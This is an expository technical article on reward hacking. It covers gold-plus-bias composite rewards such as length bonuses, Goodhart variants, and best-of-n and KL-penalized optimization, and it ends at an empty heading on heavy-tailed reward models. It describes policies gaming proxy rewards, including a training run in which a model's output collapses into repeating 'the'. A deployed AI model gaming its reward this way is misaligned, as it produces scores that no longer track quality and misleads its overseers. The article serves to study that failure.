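# Adding a known bias, such as a length bonus, to a gold reward score

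## What a gold-plus-bias reward is, and the two failures it is used to study

A gold-plus-bias reward is a score that an experiment treats as the truth, called the gold score, plus a bias that the researcher adds on purpose. Researchers use it to study reward hacking, in which training raises a system's score without a matching rise in the quality that the score stands for. The system is usually a language model, and developers commonly finish training such a model by scoring its responses and shifting it toward those that score well. The score often comes from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Scores of this kind have biases, and many are higher for long answers whether or not the length helps. In a working system, nobody knows exactly how large the bias is or what else is wrong with the score, but in a gold-plus-bias reward the researcher knows the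 bias because they set it.

Suppose a language model gives two answers to the same question. Answer A has a quality score of 0.6 and runs to 400 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write text. Answer B is worse, at 0.4, and twice as long. The researcher now adds a bonus of 0.1 for every 100 tokens:

| Answer | Quality score | Tokens | Length bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
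| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 800 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

On quality A wins, and on the total B does. The quality score here is the gold score, V. It may come from a large reward model, from a program that checks answers, or from a judge model without the added bonus; "gold" means only that the experiment takes it as true. The bias term, b, is a measurable feature of a response that earns reward whether or not it improves quality, in this case length in hundreds of tokens. The bias weight, λ, is the number that multiplies it, here 0.1. Their sum is the composite proxy, the quantity that selection or training actually maximizes:

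U = V + λb

The bias weight λ sets how much lost quality one unit of the feature can offset. B has 400 more tokens than A and 0.2 less quality, so it gets a higher reward than A when λ is above 0.05.

### Two ways to optimize a score

The simplest method is best-of-n. A researcher draws n responses from the base policy, which is the language model before any optimization, and keeps the one with the highest U. The model doesn't change. A larger n strengthens the selection and makes the pool more likely to contain a response with an unusually large amount of whatever U rewards.

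In reinforcement learning, the training program samples responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, taken to its limit, this would collapse the policy onto the single best-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

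The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses sampled from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 2.3 nats means that the optimized policy's responses are typically about ten times as probable as they were under the base policy. For best-of-n, researchers usually compute the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is only an upper bound. It is close to exact when each response is very improbable, as with long texts, and far off when the model has few possible outputs.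 With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

With a penalty strength τ, the aim of training is to maximize the average of U minus τ times the KL divergence. The best possible policy for this aim has a closed form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/τ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of response y to a given prompt, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is useful for exact calculations. For a composite proxy, the exponential splits into a quality factor, exp(V/τ), times a bias factor, exp(λb/τ).

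In this version of the two-answer example, the base policy produces A nine times as often as B. At τ = 0.1, the quality factor multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.14 and the length factor multiplies them by 55, for a product of about 7.4. A factor of 9 would be needed to offset B's rarity, so B accounts for slightly less than half of the two, at 45%. At τ = 0.05, where the penalty is weaker and the optimization stronger, the product is 55 and B's share rises to 86%. The effect of the same bonus on the output depends on the strength of optimization and on how common long, mediocre answers were at the start.

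### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, two of which matter most for composite proxies.

Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable failure of the two, because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In a simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A case with a very high proxy value probably has both a high goal value and large positive noise, so its true value is predictably lower than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is still unlikely to be the best.

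In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal holds in ordinary cases but fails in the extreme cases that optimization reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well only in the range where people made their observations, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may follow a different rule past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the relation can change sharply.

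Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy, or on something linked to it, and breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

In U = V + λb, the proxy U exceeds the gold score V by exactly λb for every response, ordinary or extreme, so the two main types of failure depend on how the feature b relates to quality. In regressional failure, length has nothing to do with quality, and selecting on U partly selects for length, so V rises by less than U does. In extremal failure, moderately long answers are as good as short ones but extremely long ones ramble. Strong enough optimization then reaches lengths at which each further token lowers quality, and V may fall after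 first rising. If V falls from the start, a third possible explanation is that longer answers were already worse among the base policy's ordinary outputs and λ was large enough to outweigh the difference. Telling these cases apart requires knowing b as well as V.

### Proxies whose error comes from training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such effects with a proxy whose error nobody had designed. Human preference labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counted as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized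 against the proxy models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

The gold score first rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting the gold score R from zero at the base policy, they fitted two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how much gold score each unit of d would add if further optimization did not reduce the gain, and β measures how quickly it does. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. By d = 5, the gain is zero. The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gently. It also has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues doubt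 that it holds for very small d. The coefficients cannot be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The meaning of its coefficients is less certain. The small models' own scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between that growth rate and α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, partly because well-behaved independent noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Their example is a proxy that keeps favoring length after length has stopped helping. β shrank steadily as the small reward models grew, which fits the idea that larger models fail less badly on unfamiliar responses. These interpretations rest on fitted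 curves, and comparison with the gold model shows how much a small model overrates a response but not why.

Researchers still use this design. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. According to them, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence is the larger of the two, moving further from the base policy gains nothing without more data.

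A proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of short stories on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold score. The gold model itself matched Reddit voters' preferences on 79% of held-out pairs, so its ratings are the truth only by stipulation.

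### Why write the error in

With a composite proxy, the researcher knows the error before the experiment starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for wanting this in training where a language model judges the responses. True quality is usually unobservable, so a rising score could mean either improvement or exploitation. A judge has many biases at once, and an observer can rarely trace a strange habit in the trained model to one of them. Researchers also don't know at which step the exploitation began, so they have no standard for testing a detection method. To address these problems, Wang, Hao and colleagues use the sum U = V + λb, where the bonus is either present or absent, and log the clean and biased scores separately.

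The bias weight λ gives the experimenter a control that a learned reward model lacks. Setting λ to zero yields a comparison run with everything else unchanged, and raising it in steps shows how large a bonus must be before it affects the outcome. Logging V and λb separately shows how much each contributes to a rise in U at every step. It does not make V reliable, because the judge that supplies this clean score keeps whatever biases it already had. Wang and colleagues treat V as a working reference for quality, "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody has added a bonus to it.

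Researchers can also build in errors other than an added bonus. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a proxy that equals the true reward except at the top of its range, where the experimenters deliberately miscalibrated it. The paper then repeats its tests with proxies trained on a gold model's labels.

### Biased scores and biased labels

In a score-level experiment, the researcher maximizes U directly, through selection or training. In a label-level experiment, the researcher uses U to label the preferred response in each pair, trains a new reward model on those labels, and then optimizes against that model.

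Under ideal conditions the two are equivalent. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If labels follow these odds, then for the answers in the table the bonus raises the probability of preferring B from 45% to 55%. A reward model that exactly fits such probabilities recovers U, up to a constant. Even small shifts in probability affect the fitted rewards. In the illustration in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a move from 50% to 53% changes the fitted difference between rewards by about 0.12.

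The equivalence fails easily. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a bonus affects the labels only when it changes which response scores higher. A λ of 0.04 would not change the label for A and B, although it would still raise B's total in a score-level experiment. Limited data and model capacity also add errors, and the new model may learn to reward some other feature that tends to accompany length.

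Label-level experiments introduce the bias in several ways. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a biased teacher label the data and sets the size of its bias with a single number, much like λ. Other experiments alter the data without using a score. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flips 6.56% of the preference labels in favor of longer responses before training a reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) inserts a small blue diamond up to eight times in a response, with counts that correlate with which response is the safe one. *RRM* (2024) puts a stock opening phrase in front of a tenth of the preferred responses, and the reward model trained on them came to favor responses that began that way. In such cases the researcher knows exactly how the data was changed, but has to test the trained model to find out how much it rewards the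 phrase or the diamond.

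## Gold score plus independent noise: quality rises more slowly but never turns down

In the simplest composite proxy, the bias is independent of quality. Suppose that the gold score V and the bias term b are both normally distributed over the base policy's responses to a prompt. A length bonus would fit this description if long answers were on average as good as short ones, and just as varied in quality. The only possible failure here is regressional, and a short calculation gives its exact size.

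### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues state the result for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. With λb as the noise, it reads:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + λ²Var(b))

The left side is the average gold score among responses whose proxy score is u. E[V] and E[U] are averages over all of the base policy's responses, and Var is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1. If a response scores one point above average on the proxy, its expected gold score is above average by that fraction of a point, and the bonus accounts for the rest. Optimization therefore raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The fraction is one half when V and λb have equal variance, and one quarter when λb has three times the variance of V.

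Let k be the fraction, and consider the remainder V − kU. Its covariance with U is Cov(V,U) − k·Var(U). Because V and b are independent, Cov(V,U) equals Var(V) and Var(U) equals Var(V) + λ²Var(b), so the remainder's covariance with U is zero. Zero covariance doesn't imply independence for most distributions, but it does here because V and U are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal. The remainder therefore has the same average at every value of U, so the average of V rises by k for each unit increase in U.

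Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. It relies on the bell curve sloping down above the mean, so that slightly lower gold scores are more common there than slightly higher ones. A response with a high proxy score is therefore more often a slightly worse response whose noise raised its score than a slightly better one whose noise lowered it. This version still requires a normal gold score and independent noise.

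### Choosing the best of 100

Let V and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let λ = 1. The proxy then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the response with the highest proxy score among 100 responses has an expected U of 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55. By the identity, half of this, 1.77, is gold score and the rest is bonus. Selecting directly on the gold score would gain 2.51 with the same 100 responses, and would need only about 16 responses to gain 1.77.

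| n | Gain in proxy | Gain in gold | Gain in gold when selecting on gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds less to the gold score than the one before, but the same is true when selecting on gold directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. This maximum therefore grows without limit, and so does the gold score in this model. At every n, selecting on the proxy yields 71% of the gold-score gain from selecting on gold directly.

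That 71% is the correlation between U and V. For jointly normal scores, the correlation also determines how often the proxy and the gold score agree on which of two random responses is better, here 75% of the time. A proxy that agreed on 90% of pairs would deliver 95% of the possible gain, and one that agreed on 60% would deliver 31%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same model of gold plus normal noise to relate a reward model's accuracy to its losses under optimization. The relation assumes that regressional Goodhart is the only kind present. Learned rewards can depart far from this relation. Among the short-story judges that Raychev and colleagues trained, the more accurate ones usually led to lower peaks in gold score.

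### When the bias is correlated with quality

Length is rarely unrelated to quality. Let ρ be the correlation between V and b over the base policy's responses, and keep both variances at 1. The covariance of V with U is now 1 + λρ, and the variance of U is 1 + λ² + 2λρ. The same argument as before gives the gain in gold from the best of 100:

2.51 · (1 + λρ) / √(1 + λ² + 2λρ)

| Correlation ρ | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
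|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.47 |

Rewarding even a feature that tends to accompany good answers lowers the gain below 2.51, because selecting on V alone is always best. With a negative correlation, the outcome depends on the bias weight. At ρ = −0.5, a bonus with λ = 1 leaves half of the possible gain, and at λ = 2 the gain is zero. At λ = 3, the proxy rises by 6.63 while the gold score falls by 0.47. The gold score falls from the first step of selection, since the formula has the same sign for every n. This can happen even if the selected responses are not unusual, because longer answers already tended to be worse among ordinary outputs. A researcher can predict the decline by measuring the correlation between V and U on samples from the base policy.

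In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze the same jointly normal model and find that the goal always rises. They assume that the goal has a larger variance than the error, which rules out the case above, where the error 3b has nine times the variance of V. They also find that a negative covariance between goal and error raises the expected goal, the opposite of the pattern in the table, because they hold the proxy threshold fixed instead of n. With λ = 0.5 and a proxy score of 3, the expected gold score is 2.1 if ρ = 0.5 and 3.0 if ρ = −0.5. But the negative correlation narrows the spread of U, so only about 1 response in 3,800 scores above 3, compared with 1 in 90 for the positive correlation. For the best of 100, the positive correlation gives the higher gold score, 2.37 against 2.17.

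Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, among responses whose proxy scores pass a high threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, although the average goal keeps growing. They call this benign Goodhart. The correlation shrinks because the remaining responses have nearly the same proxy score, while their gold scores still vary because of the noise. In this model, the proxy's failure to rank the top responses therefore does not mean that optimization has begun to do harm.

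### The same result under a KL penalty

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a formula for how any score V changes under the best policy for reward U with a KL penalty of strength τ. The gain in V equals the covariance, over the base policy's responses, between V and exp(U/τ)/Z, the factor by which the best policy multiplies each response's base probability. Estimating this gain requires only samples from the base policy and their scores, not training.

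For jointly normal scores the formula becomes very simple. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(U/τ) moves it to the right by Var(U)/τ and leaves its width unchanged. The average gold score moves by k times as much, where k is now Cov(V,U)/Var(U), so the gain in gold is

Cov(V,U) / τ

Moving a bell curve by a distance m, without changing its width, costs m²/(2·Var(U)) nats of KL divergence. In this case the cost is Var(U)/(2τ²). Substituting for τ gives the gain in terms of the divergence, with SD for the standard deviation and Corr for the correlation:

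gain in gold = SD(V) · Corr(V,U) · √(2·KL)

The gain in gold score is a straight line through zero when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the first example, with independent V and b and λ = 1, the proxy gains 2 points per unit of d and the gold score gains 1. Optimizing the gold score itself would gain 1.41. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when gold scores are independent normal draws, no policy can gain more than SD(V)·√(2·KL), so optimizing the proxy achieves a fraction of this maximum equal to the correlation between the proxy and gold scores. With ρ = −0.5 and λ = 3, the covariance between the two scores is −0.5, and the gold score falls by 0.5 at τ = 1 and by 1 at τ = 0.5.

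Best-of-n stays close to the straight line, which describes an optimum that actual training may not reach. By the usual formula, choosing among 100 responses gives a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. At that divergence, the line gives a gold gain of 1.90 in the independent example, compared with the 1.77 calculated above. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with the best achievable reward at each level of KL divergence, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, but two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

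Under the penalty at τ = 1, the gold score rises by exactly 1 point with or without the bonus, because the bonus reweights responses without regard to their quality. However, the bonus raises the KL divergence from 0.5 to 1 nat. Comparing the two runs at equal τ would therefore show no loss of quality, but at equal KL divergence, the run with the bonus would have gained 29% less.

How well the straight line holds for scores that aren't normally distributed depends on the shape of their distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the exact gain in the optimized score is τ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the optimized policy to the base policy and the other in the opposite direction. For normal scores the two divergences are equal, and the gain is proportional to the square root of either one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*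 (2024) connects square-root scaling to scores whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. Real gold scores are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, but their scaling law still fitted the results well.

### Why jointly normal error cannot cause a rise and then a fall

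Best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum both favor responses based only on the proxy score U. In a jointly normal model, the average gold score at a given U is a straight-line function of U with slope k, so raising the average proxy score by one point changes the average gold score by k points, however much optimization has already been applied. As optimization increases, gold therefore rises steadily if k is positive, falls steadily if k is negative, and stays flat if k is zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four patterns for the true reward as selection gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. The normal model allows only the first and last of these, apart from the flat case.

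The average gain over many prompts also never changes direction, even if length helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For each prompt, the gain is a fixed number times the same function of n, or times 1/τ, so the average has the same form.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows more generally that, in best-of-n, gold rises with n if the average gold score rises from each quantile of the proxy to the next, whatever the distributions look like. The proxy affects the outcome only through the average gold score at each of its quantiles, such as the median or the 99th percentile, so stretching its scale has no effect. Gold can rise and later fall only if, over some range of proxy scores, a higher score means a worse response on average.

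Such a range can occur even when scores are bell-shaped. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right or wrong answers and assume that a reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group. Accuracy first rises with n and then falls if the right answers have the higher average score and the wrong answers have the wider spread. Suppose right answers score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random right answer beats a random wrong one 80% of the time, so a little selection helps. But above a score of 2.7, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be right, because the wrong answers' wider spread gives them most of the very high scores. Yano and colleagues' formula gives roughly n = 90 as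 the point where the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one. The gold score here is 0 or 1 and the size of the error depends on it, so the gold score and the error are not jointly normal.

### How Gao and colleagues use the result

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is R(d) = d(α − βd), where α is the initial slope. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. This assumes the normal model, in which both scores follow straight lines and only noise makes their slopes differ. In the example with λ = 1, the proxy's slope is 2, α would be 1 and β would be 0.

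Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect in reinforcement learning, where their curve is d(α − β log d), assuming that the coefficients stay the same in each round and the distances add up. With r rounds, the final gold score is higher by βd·log r, and the α term does not change. On this interpretation, retraining would help against whatever causes β, but each new reward model would lose the same share to noise.

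The gap in slopes is a less reliable measurement. Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and for best-of-n a straight line fitted them poorly. The gap also depends on the proxy's scale. Halving U in the λ = 1 example would leave every ranking unchanged but make the two slopes equal. Gao and colleagues set the scale of their proxies after the experiments, by fitting them to the strength of the gold model's preferences, so the size of the gap partly reflects that choice. A composite proxy avoids the problem because U is in the same units as V, and the experimenter can record λb directly. In reinforcement learning, α is the value of R/d at d = 1, not a starting slope. Gao and colleagues could use the same α there for reward models of every size, which is surprising if α reflects noise, because larger reward models gave better gold scores overall.

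Gao and colleagues' argument that something besides this noise affected the scores is stronger, because it needs no fitted coefficient. If the identity described the whole error, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. They found that with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They conclude that either the noise broke the identity's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was present. The fall alone doesn't show which, since independent noise with heavy tails would also break the assumptions.

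## Gold score plus a heavy-tailed bias: when even independent error cancels the gains

Independent error can make the gold score rise and then fall if the error has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a proxy U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. When the proxy is a gold score plus a known bias, X is the bias term λb.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed. A value ten standard deviations above average occurs about once in 10²³ draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 1,000 draws from a power law in which P(X > x) falls as 1/x³.

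### High reward at almost no KL cost

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to the outputs on which its reward is reliable. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 implies that this can fail completely. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Scale up the probabilities of all responses that score above t, by a common factor, until they add up to c/t, and scale down the rest. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

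(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With a normal tail, −log P(U > t) grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence rises with t. The table compares a normal distribution with a power law of the same variance, for which P(U > t) = 1.54/t³, using c = 1. The average reward rises by 1 to 1.5 in every case.

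| Threshold t | Responses above t | KL cost, power law | KL cost, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.078 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 5,000 nats |

In the bottom row, the policy for the power law behaves like the base policy 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its gold score can hardly have changed. By Theorem 2, the average of a light-tailed quantity moves by an amount that shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. For a normally distributed gold score with variance 1, a divergence of 0.0017 nats allows a gain of at most 0.06. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the policy gets a very high proxy score with no more true quality than the base policy had.

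The closed-form optimum for KL-penalized training also no longer exists. Its constant Z is the average of exp(U/τ) over the base policy's responses, and for a heavy-tailed U this average is infinite at every τ, so for any policy there is another that does better on the penalized objective. The theorems therefore show only that useless high-reward policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, possibly along with quality. They expect a worse outcome when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then make its rare exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by giving up some quality elsewhere, and once the exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality lowers the reward less.

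### When light tails are enough

Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, where V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The gold score of the best KL-penalized policy then grows without limit as τ goes to zero. As in the normal case, independent error increases the KL divergence but does not change the gain in gold score at a given τ.

This argument works only if the bias factor, exp(X/τ), has a finite average at every τ, as it does for normal and bounded errors. An exponential error counts as light-tailed, but this average becomes infinite once 1/τ reaches the error's rate of decay.

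Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses with U above a threshold t and then raises t. If the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average gold score of the selected responses returns to the base policy's average as t rises (Theorem 5). If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the average gold score grows without limit (Theorem 6).

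If V is a standard normal variable independent of X, one formula covers both outcomes. Writing g for the probability density of U, integration by parts gives

E[V | U > t] = g(t) / P(U > t)

The right side is the rate at which the proxy's tail decays as the threshold rises. If X is also standard normal, this rate is about t/2 for large t, so raising the threshold keeps improving quality. If X has an exponential tail with rate r, the average gold score levels off at r. If the tail of X falls as 1/xᵃ, the average gold score is about a/t, which goes to zero as t grows. In this last case, raising the threshold from t to 2t excludes only a fixed share of the large errors, so a response can pass by having a larger error rather than higher quality.

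Theorems 4 to 6 assume independence, unlike Theorems 1 to 3. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimization fails without it, even though the error is light-tailed. The gold score V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the very high proxy scores belong to middling responses with large errors. They give the limit of the average gold score as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. In either case, the gold score stops growing.

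### A normal and a power-law bonus under best-of-n

Suppose that V is standard normal and that the researcher adds an independent bonus with variance 1. In one case the bonus is normal, and in the other it follows the power law from the previous table. A response's expected gold score under best-of-n is then:

| n | Normal bonus | Power-law bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
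| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

At n = 10, the two bonuses are almost equally harmless. With the power-law bonus, the gold score peaks at about 1.1 near n = 15 and then declines toward zero, the base policy's average. By n = 10,000, the proxy has risen by about 32 points, nearly all of it from the bonus. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 in both columns, so measuring only the correlation, or testing only small n, would not distinguish the two cases.

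The difference comes from how fast the largest of n draws grows with n. Yano and colleagues explain that extreme value theory sorts distributions into three classes by the behavior of their maxima: those with exponentially decaying tails, power-law tails, or an upper limit. The largest of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n), but for this power law it grows like the cube root of n. There are also intermediate cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a growth rate of (log n)^(1/θ) for tails that decay like exp(−x^θ).

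Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. They gave the gold score twice the standard deviation of the error, which makes the correlation between proxy and gold 0.89. With normal error, the gold score rose throughout. In all six settings with log-normal error or Student's t error, which has power-law tails, it rose and then fell. The decline began at around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of the six. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the gold score never rose noticeably.

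### Raw, logarithmic or capped length

The way a researcher measures length determines the tail of a length bonus. Response lengths appear to be fairly heavy-tailed even for a single prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found clearly heavy-tailed lengths, which it modeled with the log-normal distribution and a related distribution with a heavier tail. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found lengths consistent with heavy tails for a fixed prompt and model. However, a hundred samples per prompt reveal little about the far tail. *FineServe* (2026) analyzed real-world traffic and found that output lengths fell off faster than input lengths, although long outputs were still not negligible.

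If length is independent of quality, and quality is normally distributed, the choice of measure has these effects under strong selection:

| Length measure | Log-normal lengths | Power-law lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token count | Gold returns to base level | Gold returns to base level |
| Logarithm of count | Gold keeps rising | Gold levels off |
| Capped count | Gold keeps rising | Gold keeps rising |

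If length is log-normal, its logarithm is normal, so a bonus based on log length only slows the gains. If length follows a power law, its logarithm is exponential, and the gains have a ceiling. For example, suppose the chance of exceeding a given length falls as the inverse cube of that length, and the gold score has variance 1. With a bonus of λ times log length, the average gold score then levels off at 3/λ.

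Capping the power-law bonus at its 99th percentile would make it bounded and raise the gold gain at n = 10,000 from 0.14 to about 2.7. Around 100 of the 10,000 responses would then earn the full bonus and would differ only in quality.

Every language model has a limit on output length, so a raw token bonus is, strictly speaking, always bounded. Kwa and colleagues still treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. A high limit doesn't help much in practice, because the bonus behaves as if it had no limit until selection regularly finds responses near the limit.

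### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues also built a proxy reward by taking a reward model's score as the gold score and adding a heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, on this proxy with PPO, adjusting the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, so the bonus must have grown far faster than the word count. Kwa and colleagues present the run as a demonstration that the collapse can occur, and note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

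Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the tail more systematically. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which scores each response against others for the same prompt. A small reward model served as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold score. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while the proxy generally kept rising. When they replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in a response's probability more strongly, the gold score typically rose and leveled off.

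Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so it would not affect best-of-n. The collapse therefore came from the weight training gives to extreme scores, not from a new independent error. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards. Their setup is closer to V + X, but a policy presumably can't learn to produce random noise the way it can learn to produce length.

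### Do reward models have heavy tails?

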